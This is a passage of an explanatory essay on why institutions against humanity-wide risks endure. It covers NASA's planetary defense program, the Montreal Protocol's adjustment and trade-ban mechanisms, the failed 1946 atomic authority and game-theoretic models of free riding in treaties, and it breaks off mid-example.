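# What made some institutions against humanity-wide risks durable, and what that implies for AI

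## What counts as a durable institution against a risk to all humanity?

A humanity-wide risk is a danger that could harm people in every country and at worst cause the collapse of civilization or human extinction. Examples include large asteroid impacts, pandemics, the loss of the ozone layer and nuclear war. No government is responsible for the whole planet, so protection against these dangers depends on arrangements between states, mostly treaties and international organizations, and on national agencies that work together. Some of these institutions have lasted for decades, while others never began operating.

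Three cases show the range of outcomes. Planetary defense means searching for asteroids and comets that could strike Earth and preparing to deflect them. NASA and the European Space Agency both keep permanent offices for it, and according to the physicist Boslough (2016), after two decades of surveys astronomers would already have found any ten-kilometer, extinction-size asteroid on a collision course. The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* reports that twenty-four countries negotiated the treaty, every member of the United Nations later ratified it, and the phase-out of CFCs was global by 2010. The third case was a failure. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority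 to control atomic energy, from the uranium mine onward. The Soviet Union rejected the terms, the authority was never created, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

### Survival, activity and results

People often treat three separate questions about an institution as one: whether it still exists, whether it still does anything, and whether the danger is smaller because of it.

A durable institution survives as a working body through changes of government, funding and politics. It must exist formally, with a treaty in force or a secretariat, and it must also stay active, which is a stricter test. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), the political scientist Julia Gray counts an international organization as alive if it meets at least once a year and makes some progress toward its mandate. She calls an organization that keeps its offices open but achieves next to nothing a "zombie".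 Durability does not establish that an institution achieved results, which are the hardest to show because nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

The Arab Maghreb Union, an economic bloc in North Africa, has survived but done almost nothing. It dates from the late 1980s and, in Gray's account, went dormant within four months because of an uprising in Algeria, though meetings continued until 1994, when Libya refused its turn in the presidency. A summit in 2001 collapsed after Morocco's foreign minister stayed away, and the members did not meet in full again until 2012. A widely used dataset of international organizations nonetheless gives the union a 1, for "exists", in every year after its founding.

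The United States created the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC) in 1948 to coordinate the Marshall Plan, its aid program for rebuilding Western Europe. *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray, 2026) describes the OEEC as busy and consequential in its early years, when it allocated aid, monitored national recoveries and coordinated economic policy. Then the Marshall money wound down, negotiations over a free trade area failed, and in 1961 the members turned the OEEC into the OECD, which had a different job. This was a gentler end than closure, since the meetings continued, but the body that had run the recovery program was gone, and poor performance was not the reason.

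An institution can end because it succeeded. The campaign against smallpox stopped once the disease was eradicated, and Gray allows that decline may be the proper end for an organization that has finished its work. Dormancy can also be useful, since a dormant body keeps its legal authority and can start up again when politics change. *Death of international organizations* finds that more than a third of the intergovernmental organizations created since 1815 have died, but that figure does not show how many had finished their work.

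A perfect record of compliance can also mislead. *A Theory of International Cooperation*, by the economist Scott Barrett (1997), discusses an argument by the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom that states mostly comply with their treaties because they avoid signing demanding ones. If so, a treaty may have full membership and no violators but barely reduce the danger. The atomic plan of 1946 never produced an institution that could decay, so the question there is why the states never agreed.

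### Why states leave protection to others

Economists call protection from a humanity-wide risk a global public good, because one country's safety does not reduce another's and no country can be excluded. The eradication of smallpox, for example, protected all countries, whether or not they had paid for the campaign. A state can therefore free ride, enjoying the protection while others bear the cost.

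Inside a country, the government deals with free-riding by taxing everyone, but no such authority stands above states. William Nordhaus, in *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding* (Issues in Science and Technology), calls this the Westphalian dilemma, after the 1648 peace treaty that recognized a system of sovereign states. International law binds a state only with its consent, so even a very large majority of countries has no legal means to make the rest contribute. Cooperation also gets harder as the number of parties grows, which Nordhaus illustrates with an example from the philosopher David Hume. Two neighbors can agree to drain a meadow they share because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but a thousand neighbors would never manage it because each would look for an excuse to leave the work and expense to the others.

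Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* starts from the facts that nobody can force a country to join a treaty and that any member can withdraw. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party finds it worthwhile to join and keep it. The model in Barrett's later paper is simple enough to work through with invented numbers.

Suppose that 100 identical countries can each spend $5 billion on a measure that is worth $2 billion to every country, including itself. If all of them pay, each gets $200 billion in benefits for its $5 billion, a net gain of $195 billion. But whatever the others do, a country that stops paying saves $5 billion and loses only $2 billion. So without a treaty nobody pays, although every country would prefer that all did. More generally, when *z* countries pay, a payer receives *bz* − *c* and a non-payer receives *bz*, where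 *b* is the benefit of one contribution to each country and *c*, the cost of making it, is larger than *b*.

Now let some of the countries sign a treaty whose members decide together what is best for them as a group. Two members would not bother, since each would pay $5 billion and get back $4 billion. Three would go ahead, because each gets back $6 billion. This treaty of three is stable. If one member walked out, the remaining two would do better to stop paying, so the threat to stop is credible, and the deserter would lose its $1 billion gain. Add a fourth member and the arrangement comes apart: each of the four gains $3 billion, but one that leaves still collects $6 billion from the three that carry on. The stable treaty has three members out of a hundred and secures about 3 percent of the possible gain. (In general its size is *c* divided by *b*, rounded up.)

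With other numbers, every country joins. If each country's contribution is worth only $50.5 million to every country, it takes all 100 contributions to cover one country's cost of $5 billion. The treaty would collapse if any country left, so none does. But each country's net gain is only $50 million. Barrett proves more generally that the larger the total gains from full cooperation, the fewer countries can sustain a treaty, and that a treaty among all 200 or so states can last only when there is little to gain. Other models give similar results. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, reports that in a common type of climate model at most three countries take part.

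These results are bleak, but the models are crude. Barrett concedes that real countries are not identical, and the proof concerns only full cooperation, which leaves partial success open. It also takes the payoffs as given, although a treaty can change them. The Montreal Protocol comes very close to full cooperation, and Barrett points to its trade measures, which limit trade between members and non-members and so make it costly to stay out. In *Environment and Statecraft*, a book with information on more than three hundred environmental treaties, Barrett (2005) argues more generally that most treaties hardly change what states do, and that the successful ones change states' incentives. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, also by Barrett, argues that cooperation becomes much easier if countries know exactly where a catastrophic threshold lies and avoiding it is worth far more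 than it costs.

Economists do not quite agree on whether it is harder to get countries to join a treaty or to keep it. Barrett argues that joining is harder, because the worst a cheating member can do is what it would do if it left, so a treaty that deters departures also deters cheating. Harstad points out that a country that cheats, unlike one that openly stays out, keeps benefiting from the others' good faith until somebody notices. Much therefore depends on how quickly the parties can detect a violation through verification, which means checking whether the parties to an agreement keep it.

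### Four kinds of task

Free riding is a bigger obstacle to some kinds of protection than to others. In the standard theory of public goods, contributions add up. The economist Jack Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) showed that the result can instead depend on only the largest or only the smallest contribution. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* sorted the tasks facing states along these lines and included mutual restraint, where protection depends on states not doing something.

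| Kind of task | Protection depends on | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best shot | The largest single effort | Deflecting an asteroid | Settling who acts and who pays |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort | Eradicating a disease | Bringing in the last few countries |
| Aggregate effort | The sum of all efforts | Cutting emissions | Free riding |
| Mutual restraint | Every state holding back | Not building a weapon | Temptation, and fear that a rival will give in to it |

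One capable country could deflect an asteroid on everyone's behalf, and its own safety is reason enough to do so even if nobody else pays. Barrett therefore rates enforcement as "not normally" a challenge for such "best-shot" tasks, in a table that the research group AI Impacts (2016) reprinted. Hirshleifer seems to disagree, concluding that under-provision is worst in best-shot cases, and Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same pattern in experiments. Both can be right, because players who could each do the job are tempted to wait for one another, but a rich country with more at stake than the whole project costs has little reason to wait. Sandler (2023), in *Global Public Goods*, similarly argues that inequality between countries favors best-shot goods because it produces somebody able to supply them,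 while several capable suppliers have a coordination problem.

Eradicating a disease is the opposite kind of task, because a virus that still circulates in one country can return to all the others. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* describes how health officials in the smallpox campaign worried about "ping-pong smallpox", infections that bounce back and forth across borders. Since a country that slacks cannot rely on the efforts of the rest, the temptation to free ride should be mild, at least when countries want the same thing and can equally afford it. Often they don't. In 1960 a conference organized by the World Health Organization urged countries to synchronize their smallpox campaigns, but Brazil and many African countries declined to start vaccinating. Dedicated funding, which began in 1967, was critical in getting national programs to expand.

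Cutting greenhouse gas emissions comes closest to the textbook problem. A ton of emissions has the same effect wherever it comes from, so each country can hope that others will do the cutting. Not every country has to take part, though. The philosopher Jonathan Anomaly (2009), in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, observes that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to matter. Protecting the ozone layer is also an aggregate-effort task, but its treaty fared much better, so the kind of task cannot fully explain the outcome. The Montreal Protocol grew from 24 countries to all of them. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, would have covered 63 percent of world emissions as first designed, but by 2012 it covered barely a fifth, according to figures in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

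Mutual restraint needs little or no budget. A state that forgoes nuclear weapons saves money, but it gives up a deterrent it may badly want without being sure that its rivals have done the same. This problem was acute for the atomic plan of 1946 because one of the two main parties already had the bomb.

A single danger can also involve more than one kind of task. Barrett counts stamping out an epidemic at its source as a best-shot task, though eradicating the same disease is a weakest-link task. Likewise, keeping more states from building nuclear weapons requires mutual restraint, but securing the nuclear material is a weakest-link task because a thief needs only one badly guarded store.

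### The candidate conditions

If ozone and climate pose the same kind of task, something else must account for their different histories. For the Montreal Protocol, *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists a problem that was easy to communicate, strong scientific consensus, reasonable substitutes for CFCs, benefits that outweighed the costs for most countries, and restrictions on trade. Across the wider set of cases, from asteroids to atomic energy, four conditions are the usual candidates:

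- A shared non-human threat: the danger comes from nature and gives no state an advantage over another.
- A substitute: another product or method does the useful work of the dangerous one at an acceptable cost.
- Scientific monitoring: researchers can measure the danger itself, such as the thickness of the ozone layer or the orbit of an asteroid.
- Rewards and penalties: states gain by joining and complying, and lose by staying out or cheating.

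## Why has planetary defense lasted?

Planetary defense is the clearest example of an institution that guards against a shared, non-human threat. NASA has searched for dangerous asteroids under orders from Congress since 1998, through five presidents, and agencies in other countries now share the work. But the program is small, it missed its most important deadline, and nobody has yet had to stop an asteroid on a collision course.

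The danger from an asteroid depends mostly on its size. The magazine *Astronomy* (2025) gives one kilometer as the threshold for a global catastrophe. An asteroid of 140 meters could destroy a large city but would not end civilization. Even an 18-meter object injured more than 1,000 people when it exploded above the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's audit, *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025).

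### From Spaceguard to a permanent office

The name Spaceguard comes from a fictional asteroid-warning system in Arthur C. Clarke's 1973 novel *Rendezvous with Rama*. In 1992 a NASA workshop led by the astronomer David Morrison used the name in a proposal to Congress for an international network of six telescopes that would find nearly all asteroids larger than a kilometer within about 25 years. Nobody built that network. In July 1994, astronomers watched the fragments of comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and leave dark scars, some as wide as Earth. *Astronomy* calls the collision a wake-up call for Congress and NASA.

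In 1998 Congress ordered NASA to search for all asteroids larger than a kilometer, with the goal of finding 90 percent by 2008. Astronomers knew of about 200 at the time, or roughly 20 percent. NASA narrowly missed the deadline. The National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) describes the agency as close to the goal in 2009, and NASA has since passed it. In 2025 NASA counted 874 known asteroids of this size and estimated that 50 remained to be found, which makes the catalog about 95 percent complete.

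NASA has made much less progress on the second goal. In 2005 Congress told it to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects (asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's) of 140 meters or more by 2020. But Congress authorized no additional money for the job (Astronomy, *We still can't protect Earth from potentially hazardous asteroids*). By April 2025 NASA had found about 45 percent, up from 24 percent in September 2014. At that pace, reaching 90 percent would take about two more decades. In February 2026 Kelly Fast, NASA's planetary defense officer, put the share at about 40 percent (The Washington Times, 2026). The gap between the two figures probably reflects rounding and uncertainty about how many such asteroids exist.

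The search for near-Earth asteroids is less complete than the total number found suggests. That total passed 40,000 in November 2025, according to ESA's *40 000 near Earth asteroids discovered*, but most of these are smaller than 140 meters. NASA had found 11,373 of the larger ones and expected about 14,000 more. In an older estimate, NASA calculated that cataloging 90 percent of these larger asteroids would remove 99 percent of the risk to people from an undetected asteroid hitting Earth.

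Congress kept supporting the program after it missed its deadline. In 2022 it directed NASA to prioritize a new space telescope for the search and required annual reports until the agency reaches its 90 percent detection target. The 2005 law had also written asteroid warning into NASA's statutory purposes, so a new administrator could not simply drop it.

In 2014 the NASA Office of Inspector General found one program executive in charge of a loosely structured collection of research activities, and recommended a formal program. NASA officials used that recommendation to justify setting up a permanent office, the Planetary Defense Coordination Office, in 2016. The office oversees the searches and issues warnings, but in May 2025 it still had only one full-time civil servant managing it, with help from one contractor.

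International coordination developed alongside it. In 2013, the year of the Chelyabinsk explosion, the United Nations General Assembly welcomed a proposal for two bodies, and both began work the following year. Neither can order a government to act. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) links the observatories, space agencies and independent astronomers who find and track asteroids. By May 2025 it had more than 70 signatories from about 30 countries. In the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), space agencies work out what a spacecraft could do about a particular threat.

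### From a moving dot to a warning

Telescopes photograph the same patch of sky several times a night so that software can pick out points of light that move against the stars. NASA pays for the main surveys, including the Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona and Pan-STARRS in Hawaii. Observers all over the world send their measurements to the International Astronomical Union's Minor Planet Center, which NASA also funds. The center computes a first orbit and publishes the data.

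NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies in California then fits a more precise orbit. Its Scout system checks new detections for any that might hit soon, and its Sentry system keeps checking confirmed objects for possible impacts over the next century. The European Space Agency keeps its own list, which had 1,905 objects according to its NEO Coordination Centre's *Newsletter February 2026* (2026), nearly all with very small chances of impact.

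The estimated probability that an asteroid will hit Earth can climb for weeks even though the asteroid is going to miss. Many slightly different orbits fit a few nights of observations, so on the date of a possible collision the asteroid could be anywhere along a thin strip of space. The impact probability is roughly the share of that strip that Earth covers. Earth is about 13,000 kilometers wide, so if the strip is 1.3 million kilometers long and every position on it is equally likely, the chance of impact is 1 percent. If new observations shorten the strip to 430,000 kilometers and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3 percent. If the next observations shorten the strip again and Earth is now outside it, the chance drops to nearly zero.

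This happened with asteroid 2024 YR4. A telescope of the Asteroid Terrestrial-impact Last Alert System, another survey, discovered it in December 2024, and Sentry flagged a possible impact on December 22, 2032. Early estimates put the asteroid's size at 40 to 90 meters. In January 2025, the probability of impact passed 1 percent, NASA's threshold for a formal warning about any object larger than 10 meters. The Planetary Defense Coordination Office then alerted NASA's leadership, which is responsible for informing the White House, Congress and other federal agencies. As IAWN's coordinator, NASA also notified the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs.

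IAWN's members kept observing the asteroid, and the probability of impact peaked at about 3 percent in mid-February. SMPAG discussed the asteroid early that month and put off any recommendation about a spacecraft until the orbit was clearer. Within weeks, further observations had cut the risk for the next century to a negligible level. The ESA NEO Coordination Centre's *Newsletter January 2026* (2026) describes the episode as the first such opportunity for planetary defenders since the asteroid Apophis two decades earlier. The warning procedure worked, but mission planning, the next step, had barely started when the threat went away.

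### The one deflection test

NASA has tried deflecting an asteroid with a kinetic impactor, a spacecraft that rams an asteroid to change its path. On September 26, 2022, its DART spacecraft struck Dimorphos, a 151-meter moonlet that circles a larger asteroid, Didymos. Neither threatened Earth. They suited a test because astronomers could time the moonlet's orbit from the ground before and after the impact. The spacecraft weighed 580 kilograms and hit at 6.1 kilometers per second. It shortened the moonlet's orbit of just under 12 hours by roughly 33 minutes, according to Astronomy Now's *NASA’s spacecraft impact left stadium-sized crater in asteroid, ESA’s Hera reveals* (2026). NASA had counted any change above 73 seconds as a success.

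DART changed its target's speed by only about 2.7 millimeters per second. Over ten years, a nudge of that size moves an asteroid about 850 kilometers, or up to roughly three times as far counting the change in how long each orbit around the sun takes. Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometers, so a single DART would often be too little even with a decade's notice. Defenders would need a heavier spacecraft, several spacecraft, or more time, which is the practical reason for finding asteroids early.

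DART moved Dimorphos further than models had predicted, and nobody could tell from Earth how the impact had changed its mass, shape and interior. The European Space Agency (ESA) sent a second spacecraft, Hera, to find out. ESA's *Hera spacecraft in ‘rectangular orbit’ around target asteroids* reports that it has arrived and begun its early survey from 25 to 30 kilometers away. ESA's first close images, released on November 25, 2026, show a crater almost as wide as Dimorphos. Dimorphos used to keep one face toward Didymos but now tumbles, and hundreds of boulders are moving around the pair. Engineers need such measurements to predict what an impactor would do to a different asteroid.

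### The new telescope and its budget

NEO Surveyor, the space telescope that Congress told NASA to prioritize, is supposed to finish the 140-meter catalog. It will detect heat, which makes it better at finding dark asteroids that reflect little visible light but glow in the infrared. From space, it can also find objects approaching from the direction of the sun, which observatories on the ground cannot see. NASA requires it to find two-thirds of the potentially hazardous asteroids of this size within five years and aims for 90 percent within 12. If it launches by June 2028 and meets the 12-year goal, it would complete the task around 2040, some 20 years late.

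Underfunding caused part of the delay and made the project more expensive. NASA expected to need $174.2 million for it in 2023 but received $90 million. Because of such shortfalls, managers had to replan the mission, the launch slipped from 2026 to 2028, and the estimated cost rose from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. In October 2026, NASA was still assembling the spacecraft and had fitted solar arrays to its sunshade (NASA 2026).

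Funding for the NEO Surveyor telescope has recently been more secure. For 2026, the White House requested $266.3 million for it and Congress gave it $300 million, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. For 2027, the White House proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 46 percent but kept NEO Surveyor. In May 2026, the House Appropriations Committee rejected much of the cut and recommended $283.7 million for the telescope to keep its launch on schedule, according to *FY2027 Appropriations Update* (Villafranca, 2026).

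The telescope accounts for most of what the United States spends on planetary defense. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) requested $304.2 million for all planetary defense work, which is less than a dollar per American and just over 1 percent of the $24.4 billion NASA received for the year. It also planned for spending to fall to around $80 million a year from 2028, after most of the telescope's costs.

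### Why it survived

Planetary defense has had few opponents because no state or industry profits from asteroids, and the search for them does not require governments to phase out a product or give up a weapon. This lack of opposition does not explain who pays for the program.

The nature of the task better explains why planetary defense has lasted. It is close to a best-shot task, meaning one that a single country can do for everybody, and NASA pays for the leading surveys, the data center and the orbit calculations. Free riding by other countries has slowed the work but could not stop it.

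Low cost is the explanation that needs the most qualification, because cheap programs are easy to neglect as well as easy to keep. The NASA Office of Inspector General describes a long-standing disadvantage inside NASA, where planetary defense counts as applied science and has to compete for money with exploration missions that scientists tend to value more. Congress did not fund its own 2005 goal, and the budget gaps that delayed NEO Surveyor were small for a space agency. Low cost did let the searches continue through these years of indifference, since budget cutters had little to gain from cutting a few tens of millions of dollars.

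Being nearly ready to launch seems to explain NEO Surveyor's survival in the 2027 budget request at least as well as its purpose, finding dangerous asteroids, does. Dreier (2026) points out in *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* that the White House also spared Dragonfly, a mission to one of Saturn's moons, and the Roman Space Telescope. All three were near the end of construction. Asteroid monitoring is popular, with six in ten Americans calling it a top priority for NASA in a Pew survey, but the 2027 budget does not prove that asteroid defense has special political protection. A year earlier, the White House had proposed canceling a mission to study Apophis, an asteroid that will pass within 20,000 miles of Earth in April 2029.

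Public data has probably mattered most for international cooperation. When asteroid 2024 YR4 appeared, no government had to rely on NASA's assessment of the danger, because observatories in many countries were tracking it and Europe was calculating the odds of impact itself. Such a discovery would also be hard to keep secret, since other astronomers can see the same object. IAWN therefore needs no inspectors, and an astronomer can contribute without any agreement between governments.

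A single case can't show which of these conditions was indispensable. The timing of progress suggests that a rich country's willingness to pay mattered most, and that a numerical goal in law helped. The goal helped because it turned a vague duty into a shortfall that auditors could measure and legislators could ask about.

### Is it a success of cooperation?

Planetary defense may well have lasted because it has asked so little of its members. They share observations, which costs them almost nothing, and they have never had to split the cost of a large rescue or choose whose territory to protect first. Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin, in *Enabling planetary defense*, argue that in the case of the asteroid 2024 YR4 the public saw "the activation of a plan to make a plan". No country has a clear mandate to act, and SMPAG has noted that no nation seems willing to take on the responsibility. Wiener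 and Hamilton, in *Interplanetary Risk Regulation*, also argue that present national and international arrangements do not manage the asteroid risk adequately.

Cost would probably not stop governments from deflecting an asteroid headed for a city. The DART deflection test cost roughly $325 million, far less than a city is worth. NASA and the Federal Emergency Management Agency have also held five impact exercises since 2013, and in May 2025 SMPAG's members worked through a simulated threat at an international conference. These exercises can help agencies work out procedures, but they cannot show how governments would behave with a real city at stake.

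Disagreement over where the asteroid might land is harder to resolve. Before an impact, astronomers can narrow the possible sites only to a "risk corridor", a band across the globe that crosses some countries and misses most others. For the asteroid 2024 YR4, the possible sites included places in India. Deflecting an asteroid moves its expected impact point, so a deflection that only partly works could spare one country and hit another. SMPAG's legal experts call shifting the risk from one region to another "extremely problematic". Countries that share a threat while astronomers are still searching can therefore come into conflict once a particular asteroid has a predicted impact date. Kendal and her coauthors want governments to agree in advance on who may act and under what criteria, which seems sensible because governments don't yet know whose territory will be at risk.

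Planetary defense's dependence on American money is a plainer weakness. Since 2021, four budget decisions in Washington have moved the catalog's expected completion date or threatened related missions, and IAWN has no money to replace NASA's surveys. This dependence has lessened. Europe built Hera and runs its own risk assessments, and China has reportedly recruited experts for a planetary defense team. But no other government has taken on a telescope equivalent to NEO Surveyor, so in this respect the institution's durability depends on Congress's continued interest.

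The law is also unsettled in the cases where failure would be worst. Specialists generally think a nuclear explosion is the only option for an asteroid that is wider than two kilometers or discovered late. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits nuclear explosions in space, and the Outer Space Treaty bars states from stationing nuclear weapons in orbit. SMPAG's legal group concluded that a nuclear explosive device for deflection would count as a nuclear weapon. Kendal and colleagues consider it arguable whether the test ban applies, because it was meant to protect the human environment from radioactivity and a deflection would happen far from Earth. They also suggest that the UN Security Council could approve a single exception. A state facing destruction would probably go ahead whatever the treaties said, so the legal uncertainty may do more harm beforehand, by discouraging the preparations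 a mission would need to succeed.

Liability creates a similar problem even if a deflection mission uses no nuclear devices. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a state that launches a space object must pay for any damage the object causes on the ground, whether or not the state was at fault. Because no state has a duty to deflect an asteroid, a government would owe nothing if it did not act, but might be liable if it tried to deflect one and failed. Whether the convention would apply is contested, since the asteroid would cause the damage.

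The best-known objection concerns misuse. In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in *Nature* that a technology able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push a harmless one toward it. Many more asteroids pass close to Earth than hit it, so a malicious user would have many to choose from, even though a real threat might not appear for centuries. They feared that building a deflection system in advance could create a greater danger than the one it removed, a problem that became known as the deflection dilemma.

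Kendal and colleagues report that practical constraints have mostly discredited the fear of asteroids as weapons. An attacker would have to reach a suitable object, push it with great precision and then wait, probably for years, while astronomers around the world watched its orbit change. A state with nuclear missiles has no use for such a slow and public weapon. These constraints do more to deter a calculating government than to prevent an accident. A botched deflection could send an asteroid through a "gravitational keyhole", a small region near Earth where the planet's gravity would bend the asteroid's path into a collision on a later pass.

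Misuse of the equipment is a more immediate concern. A kinetic impactor closely resembles an anti-satellite weapon, and a laser that can vaporize rock can also disable a satellite. If one country kept such a system on standby, its rivals would have reason to be suspicious, but no country does so now. The Washington Times reported in February 2026 that officials saw no way to deflect the asteroids that surveys have yet to find. The surveys run every night, but the deflection hardware does not exist. This is close to what Sagan and Ostro wanted, although a shortage of money is a more likely reason for it than their warning.

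## Why did the Montreal Protocol succeed?

Unlike planetary defense, the Montreal Protocol required industries to give something up. Governments had to end production of chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans, insulating foam and electronics, and they have almost finished. By November 2026 its members had phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty. The 1987 text required only a 50 percent cut in CFCs, which would not have achieved this. But it also gave members a quick way to agree on deeper cuts and made it costly for other countries to stay out.

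### From a prediction to a treaty

CFCs came onto the market around 1930 as refrigerants that were neither flammable nor toxic. They are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that CFCs therefore drift up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, forming chlorine monoxide and ordinary oxygen. When the chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom, it releases the chlorine to react again, so one chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules.

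In 1978, before anyone had observed any loss of ozone, the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. Governments then lost much of their urgency, partly because the forecasts kept changing. The US National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of eventual ozone loss from roughly 16 percent in its 1979 report to between 2 and 4 percent in 1984.

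In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which "recognized stratospheric ozone depletion" as a global problem (WMO, 2025). It committed them to cooperate on research and set up a framework for later agreements, but it did not require them to cut production of ozone-depleting chemicals.

Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that average October ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to about 200 in 1984. (A hundred Dobson units of ozone would form a layer one millimeter thick at ground level.) No model had predicted this, because the models had left out the icy clouds of the Antarctic stratosphere, whose particles help chlorine destroy ozone much faster.

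The ozone hole renewed press coverage of ozone depletion, but it was not the formal basis for the treaty. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* that the talks relied on forecasts of global ozone loss because scientists still disagreed about what caused the hole. The United States wanted to cut CFCs by up to 95 percent in stages, while the European Community preferred a cap on production. They agreed to cut CFCs by half. Twenty-four governments and the European Community signed *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* on September 16, 1987, and it entered into force on January 1, 1989.

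Strong evidence that chlorine was causing the ozone hole came two weeks after the protocol was signed. Research aircraft had flown into the hole and found that chlorine monoxide rose where ozone fell. Governments had therefore agreed to the first cuts before scientists settled the cause, but they had this evidence when they made the much deeper cuts that followed.

### Limits that members can tighten

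The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits how much of each group of chemicals a country may produce and consume, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 100 tons, imports 20 and exports 30 has consumed 90. Its government can calculate this from the records of a few factories and the customs service, without tracking millions of refrigerators. The treaty also weights each chemical by how much ozone it destroys, so a country can start with whichever chemicals in a group are cheapest to give up.

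The schedule for CFCs became much stricter within five years:

| Meeting | Limit on the main CFCs in industrialized countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze at 1986 levels, then a cut of 50 percent by the end of the 1990s |
| London, 1990 | Complete phase-out by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Cut of 75 percent by 1994 and complete phase-out by 1996, except for uses the members agree are essential |

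Normally, governments that want to strengthen a treaty have to negotiate an amendment and then wait for each parliament to ratify it. The Protocol has a faster procedure, called an adjustment, for chemicals it already covers. The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before a meeting, and the members try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes a majority of both the developing countries and the others. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after official notice. For example, the adjustments agreed in Copenhagen in November 1992 took effect for every member on September 22, 1993, according to the *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone*.

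In practice the members have decided by consensus, but the possibility of a vote probably makes it harder for one country to hold out. Climate negotiators never adopted a voting rule for such decisions, and Stiell (2026) acknowledged in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* that the main political text of their annual conference failed in 2026 for lack of consensus. A government that cannot accept an adjustment to the Protocol can withdraw on a year's notice, but it would then face the treaty's trade ban.

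Adding new chemicals to the protocol requires an amendment rather than an adjustment, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. The members have adopted five amendments, in 1990, 1992, 1997, 1999 and 2016.

The members must base any adjustment on a scientific and technical assessment, which they must carry out at least every four years. They have set up three standing panels to cover the state of the ozone layer, the effects of ozone loss, and technology and costs. The scientific panel draws on hundreds of experts from around the world. It has published the executive summary of its latest report, and the rest is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). This schedule means the members regularly have to consider whether their limits are strict enough, even when ozone is not in the news.

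Article 5 of the treaty let developing countries delay their cuts by ten years if they consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the originally controlled chemicals per person. The treaty also let factories in industrialized countries keep making limited amounts of CFCs for developing countries' basic needs until 2010, so developing countries had less reason to build their own CFC plants. The delay was dangerous because China and India consumed little per person but had huge populations that were about to buy refrigerators.

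The procedure for members that miss their targets is lenient at first. Article 8 left the details for later, and the members settled them in 1992. A committee of ten countries examines each case, and a government can report itself. The members can offer technical or financial help, issue a formal caution, or suspend the country's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade in the chemicals.

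Russia tested this procedure in 1995, when it announced that it would miss the 1996 deadline. The other members restricted Russian exports of the chemicals and backed international funding for the phase-out. Donors then paid to close the Russian plants. Production stopped in 2000, almost five years late, but Russia stayed in the treaty. Under a later article that the Ozone Secretariat reproduces, a country that cannot stop production on time must also ban exports of used and recycled stocks, so that it does not supply other countries.

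### The ban on trade with non-members

These rules bind only members, so a country could have avoided them by not joining. Article 4 discourages this by restricting trade with non-members. The 1987 version, reproduced in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, gave members one year after the treaty took effect to ban imports of CFCs and halons, a related group of fire-fighting chemicals, from non-members. From 1993, developing-country members could not export them to non-members either. Members also had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, and stop importing those from non-members too. A non-member could escape the import bans by showing that it met the treaty's limits anyway. The amended text, also in *Article 4*, extends the import ban to newer groups of chemicals.

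The trade ban applies chemical by chemical. A notice from the Global Atmosphere Division (1993), a government office, warned that countries failing to ratify the 1990 amendment would count as non-members for the chemicals it had added. A government that joined the original treaty but skipped a later amendment would therefore lose some trade.

Barrett's *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) explains that trade restrictions can serve two purposes. They can stop leakage, where manufacture of a restricted product moves to countries that don't restrict it. They can also punish non-participation directly, and when used this way they can be blunt. Barrett's trade game shows how such a punishment can change the outcome. Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021) give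 the formulas, and small invented numbers are enough to show the effect.

In a simple model with ten equal countries, joining the treaty costs a country 6 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. This creates a free-rider problem. A country that joins alone loses 5, so none of them join, though each would gain 4 if they all did.

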